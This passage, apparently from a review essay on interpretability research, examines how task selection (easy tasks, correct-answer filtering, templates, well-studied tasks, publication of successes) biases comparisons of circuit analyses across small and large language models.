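Only IOI, the John and Mary task, has results for all four models, and its circuits are close to perfect at every size, so IOI alone shows little difference between sizes. Llama is the only model with a result for every task, and its distance rises from 0.01 on IOI to 0.18 on the harder science questions. Arithmetic doesn't fit this pattern, and the tasks differ in content as well as difficulty, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the effect of difficulty. Still, they suggest that limiting a comparison to tasks small models can do biases it toward optimistic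 results.

The gaps in the table have two main causes. Qwen and Gemma have no arithmetic results because they split numbers into single digits, so many answers take more than one token. The other gaps probably reflect low accuracy. Mueller and colleagues' general rule is that a model should do a task well, and the results fit an accuracy cut-off somewhere between 73% and 79%. When accuracy is measured by which of the offered options a model prefers, every multiple-choice combination of model and task they included scores at least 79%, and every one they left out scores at most 73%.

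When interpretability is measured by circuit size, the same condition can make large models look less interpretable than they are, because a large model may spread a simple task over more attention heads without making it any harder to explain.

### Answers the model gets right

Researchers often discard the prompts that a model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues did this in the second part of their benchmark, which tests whether a pattern of activity represents a particular step in a procedure. They dropped every example where the model failed on either the original prompt or an altered version of it. Dropping these examples makes all models look more orderly and removes the errors that someone worried about safety might most want explained.

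Keeping only the questions each model answers correctly can bias a comparison of sizes. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions, ranked by difficulty from 1 to 100. The small model answers the easiest 60 correctly and the large model the easiest 90. If researchers keep only these correct answers, the average difficulty is 30.5 for the small model and 45.5 for the large one. The comparison is then partly capability-matched, even though both models were given the same dataset. If harder questions take more effort to explain, the bias is pessimistic, because it makes the large model look harder to interpret.

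Researchers can avoid this by keeping only the questions that both models answer correctly. That restores a fixed task but limits the study to questions the small model can answer. Venkatesh's two sets of facts show how much the choice of questions can matter.

### Templates and one-token answers

Many circuit methods compare a prompt with an altered version position by position, so both must have the same number of tokens. The margin also requires a single right token to compare with a wrong one. Mueller and colleagues therefore used only names that are one token long in all four models, and only subtractions with a positive result.

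These requirements can exclude a model for reasons that have little to do with its ability. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* leaves a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model out of its arithmetic experiments because the model scored 28.6% on sums such as "10 + 50 =". The model's tokenizer splits most two- and three-digit numbers, so the expected answer was often just a fragment of the number. Exclusions like this mostly affect comparisons between model families, because models in the same family normally split text the same way, and they don't consistently favour large or small models.

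The need for a template also limits what researchers learn from the harder tasks they do include. In the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues could replace one noun or colour with another. The science questions have no common template, so they changed only the order of the options or the labels in front of them, which left the scientific content the same. The resulting circuits probably show mainly how Llama turns its answer into a letter, and reveal much less about how it uses scientific knowledge to reach that answer.

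Studies that require tasks to have a template and a one-token answer make larger models look easier to interpret than they are. Much of what only larger models can do, such as writing a long program or a proof, has neither, so these studies leave it out however well a model performs.

### Tasks that others have already studied

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and the two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had not. They were concerned that if everyone works on the same tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks. Their choices now influence other researchers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition in which teams submitted new methods to be evaluated on this benchmark.

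A researcher who knows how GPT-2 small does IOI can notice the same mechanism in a larger model more easily than a new one, which biases the researcher toward concluding that mechanisms carry over. Sun and Toneva's comparison avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a description of the algorithm.

Small models can also look easier to interpret because researchers have already studied them more. *Not All Attention Is Equal* scores 21 attention-related methods for interpretability on a scale of 1 to 10, but notes that the score mainly reflects which tools and theories exist for each type of model. A method with a low score may be possible to analyse once someone develops the tools. The same could be true of model size. GPT-2 small may seem easy to interpret partly because many people have spent years studying it. If so, comparisons with it make larger models look harder to interpret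 than they are.

Choosing a task that people solve with a familiar procedure doesn't guarantee that researchers will find that procedure in a model. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for a pattern of activity that represents carrying a one, as people do when they add on paper. They copied the pattern from one sum into another and checked whether the answer changed as the procedure predicts. The best result for Llama was 65%, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance. The researchers suggest that these models may not represent the carried digit, or may represent it in a form their methods could not find.

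### Analyses that worked

That negative result is public because a benchmark includes every score. In an ordinary case study, researchers who can't make sense of a behaviour often move on to another one. If analyses succeeded for 60% of the behaviours tried in small models and 20% of those tried in large ones, but only the successes were published, analysis would appear to succeed every time for both.

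This bias makes results look better than they are, and it grows with model size if failures are more common in larger models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* describes the same problem in another part of the field, where published speed measurements come disproportionately from methods that outperformed competing methods. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. This estimate is valuable because few other studies report such a rate.

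The effort of analysing very large models probably adds to the effect. They take more computation and often more manual work, so researchers have good reason to start with a behaviour that looks promising. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, chose the exam topics on which the largest Chinchilla model did best.

### Easy benchmarks and written reasoning

Easy tasks tend to make a model's circuits look tidy, but they make its written reasoning look unimportant. On most of the benchmarks Lanham and colleagues used, their largest model could usually answer without reasoning first, so its low reliance on written reasoning was partly a result of the questions. This bias makes monitoring models by reading what they write look less promising than it is.

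This problem is also likely to get worse over time. Researchers like to keep the same benchmark so they can compare new results with old ones, but the benchmark gets easier for each generation of models. Measured reliance on written reasoning could fall year after year even if models depended entirely on it for the hardest problems they could solve.

Xin's box puzzle has the opposite bias, because most of its problems were too long for the tested models to solve without writing out their steps. Its result is optimistic for problems that a large model can solve without doing so.

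### How far a circuit applies beyond its examples

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. A circuit derived from a single template falls well short of predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Two studies tested whether such circuits even apply to closely related prompts.

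*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differ, for example, in the number of people in the sentence, the word order or the kind of name. For each variant, the researchers found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections and tested it on related variants. They counted a failure when the circuit was less faithful on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

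In 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in seven, neither did. When the names in IOI were replaced with "Person X" and "Person Y", neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts in any of the three models. Some of the other failures were small, and in arithmetic no circuit fell short by more than about 0.03.

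The variants most relevant to model size are those that make a task more complex. One version of IOI has three people, two of whom give something to the third. The table shows how faithful each circuit was on each version.

| Model | Three people: own circuit | Three people: two-person circuit | Two people: own circuit | Two people: three-person circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
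| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In every model, the circuit for the complex version also works on the simple one, but the circuit for the simple version fails on the complex one. The simple task may use only part of the mechanism that the complex task needs. If so, a study that compares model sizes only on two-person sentences may miss the parts hardest to explain, which again biases the results toward optimism.

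A more complex prompt isn't always harder for the model, though. In another task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model has to say what one box contains. Qwen2.5 7B was right 68% of the time with two objects and 98% with five. Researchers who use complexity to vary difficulty therefore need to check each model's accuracy.

The study's failure count also leaves out some poor matches. On the two-object prompts, Qwen's circuit for eight objects had a faithfulness of 1.98, so it favoured the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model did. The researchers counted this as a success because they looked only for scores that were too low.

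High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism either. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet a circuit found from an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Someone who thought the mixture was one task could have wrongly concluded that the circuit contained one mechanism.

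Li and Subramani studied how circuits vary between examples of the same task. In five models with two to four billion parameters, they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples from each of six tasks. Each circuit contained the most important 10% of the model's units. They then measured what share of each circuit's units appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons inside the MLPs. Circuits of heads and MLPs therefore stay much the same from one example to the next, but they are not very specific to a task, since ablating a task's own circuit was hardly worse than ablating a different task's. The neuron circuits changed from example to example but were much more specific to their task. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by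 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's.

So if small and large models have similar IOI circuits at the level of heads and MLPs, part of the similarity may come from general components that would appear in the circuit for any task. Tigges and colleagues also tested what the heads do, so their findings are less open to this objection. At the level of neurons, there may be no stable circuit to compare.

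Addition again gave clearer results than most tasks. Li and Subramani ablated components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit for the task they compared it with. This removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For most other tasks, ablating the components outside the shared part had little effect, or hurt other tasks as much as the task itself.

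The method used to find a circuit can affect the result more than the task does. Li and Subramani found that two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. Comparing small and large models using a different method for each could therefore be almost meaningless.

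### The distance from present ability

In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best public model at the time had a time horizon of about an hour on a set of mostly software tasks, and models have improved a great deal since.

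Most circuits explain how a model chooses one next word. Even the rhyme planning that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers only one line of verse. If a person takes two seconds to complete the John and Mary sentence, a one-hour task is 1,800 times as long.

A model does a long task one token at a time, so the methods could in principle apply to any step. But if a model spends thousands of tokens finding a fault in a large program, a circuit could explain how the model closed a bracket in the repaired code without explaining why it focused on that part of the program.

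METR's measure also depends on which tasks are chosen. Models may do better on work with a checkable answer than on work that is hard to grade, so their time horizon may be shorter for much of what skilled people do. Even a time horizon of a few minutes would leave a large gap.

### The case for simple tasks

Despite these biases, one good reason to keep using simple tasks is that researchers can know the right explanation in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified, then tested whether each method ranked the connections in that circuit above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one scored 0.44.

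The test also exposed a problem with replacing the signal in each connection separately and measuring the effect. This seems like the most trustworthy method, and it gave the best result for IOI in GPT-2 small, but it scored only 0.28, worse than random, on the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that the effects of single connections don't reliably predict the effect of removing many at once. Researchers couldn't have seen this problem without a known circuit, so those studying a hard task in an ordinary model could easily trust a misleading result.

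Simple tasks also allow cleaner controls. The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so they test whether a model can pick the right letter without testing its factual knowledge. The science questions use the same format but require knowledge. Researchers can compare the two in one model to begin separating the mechanism that supplies the knowledge from the mechanism that gives the answer. Such a control would be much harder to find for a day-long software task.

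Only a simple task provides a baseline at every model size. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, for example, GPT-2 small would have no results without IOI.

Researchers can also find unexpected methods in simple tasks. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, where a person might use ordinary carrying. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, but the task was simple enough for them to recognise the unfamiliar method.

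These are good arguments for testing methods on simple tasks and for including at least one simple task in every comparison of sizes, but they don't justify assuming that hard tasks would give the same trend. Adding people to the IOI sentences or numbers to a sum would keep most of the advantages and give some evidence about the effect of difficulty.

### Selection in the main studies

The table lists how the main studies chose their tasks and how those choices most likely bias what the studies suggest about large models. The biases listed are judgements about direction only, since nobody has measured their size.

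| Study | How the researchers selected tasks | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Short, well-studied tasks that small models can do | Optimistic about shared mechanisms, pessimistic about circuit size |
| Gao and colleagues | Small handwritten tasks with two possible answers | Optimistic |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Exam topics on which the largest model does best | Optimistic |
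| Lindsey and colleagues | Published examples in which the tracing worked | Optimistic |
| Venkatesh, each model's own facts | Every fact the model gets right, even by a small margin | Optimistic, because weakly held facts break sooner |
| Lanham and colleagues | Standard benchmarks, many of them easy for the largest model | Pessimistic |
| Xin | A puzzle that is mostly too long to solve without writing | Optimistic |
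| Mueller and colleagues | Two well-studied tasks and two new ones, for models that do them well | Optimistic, but less so because they include poor results |
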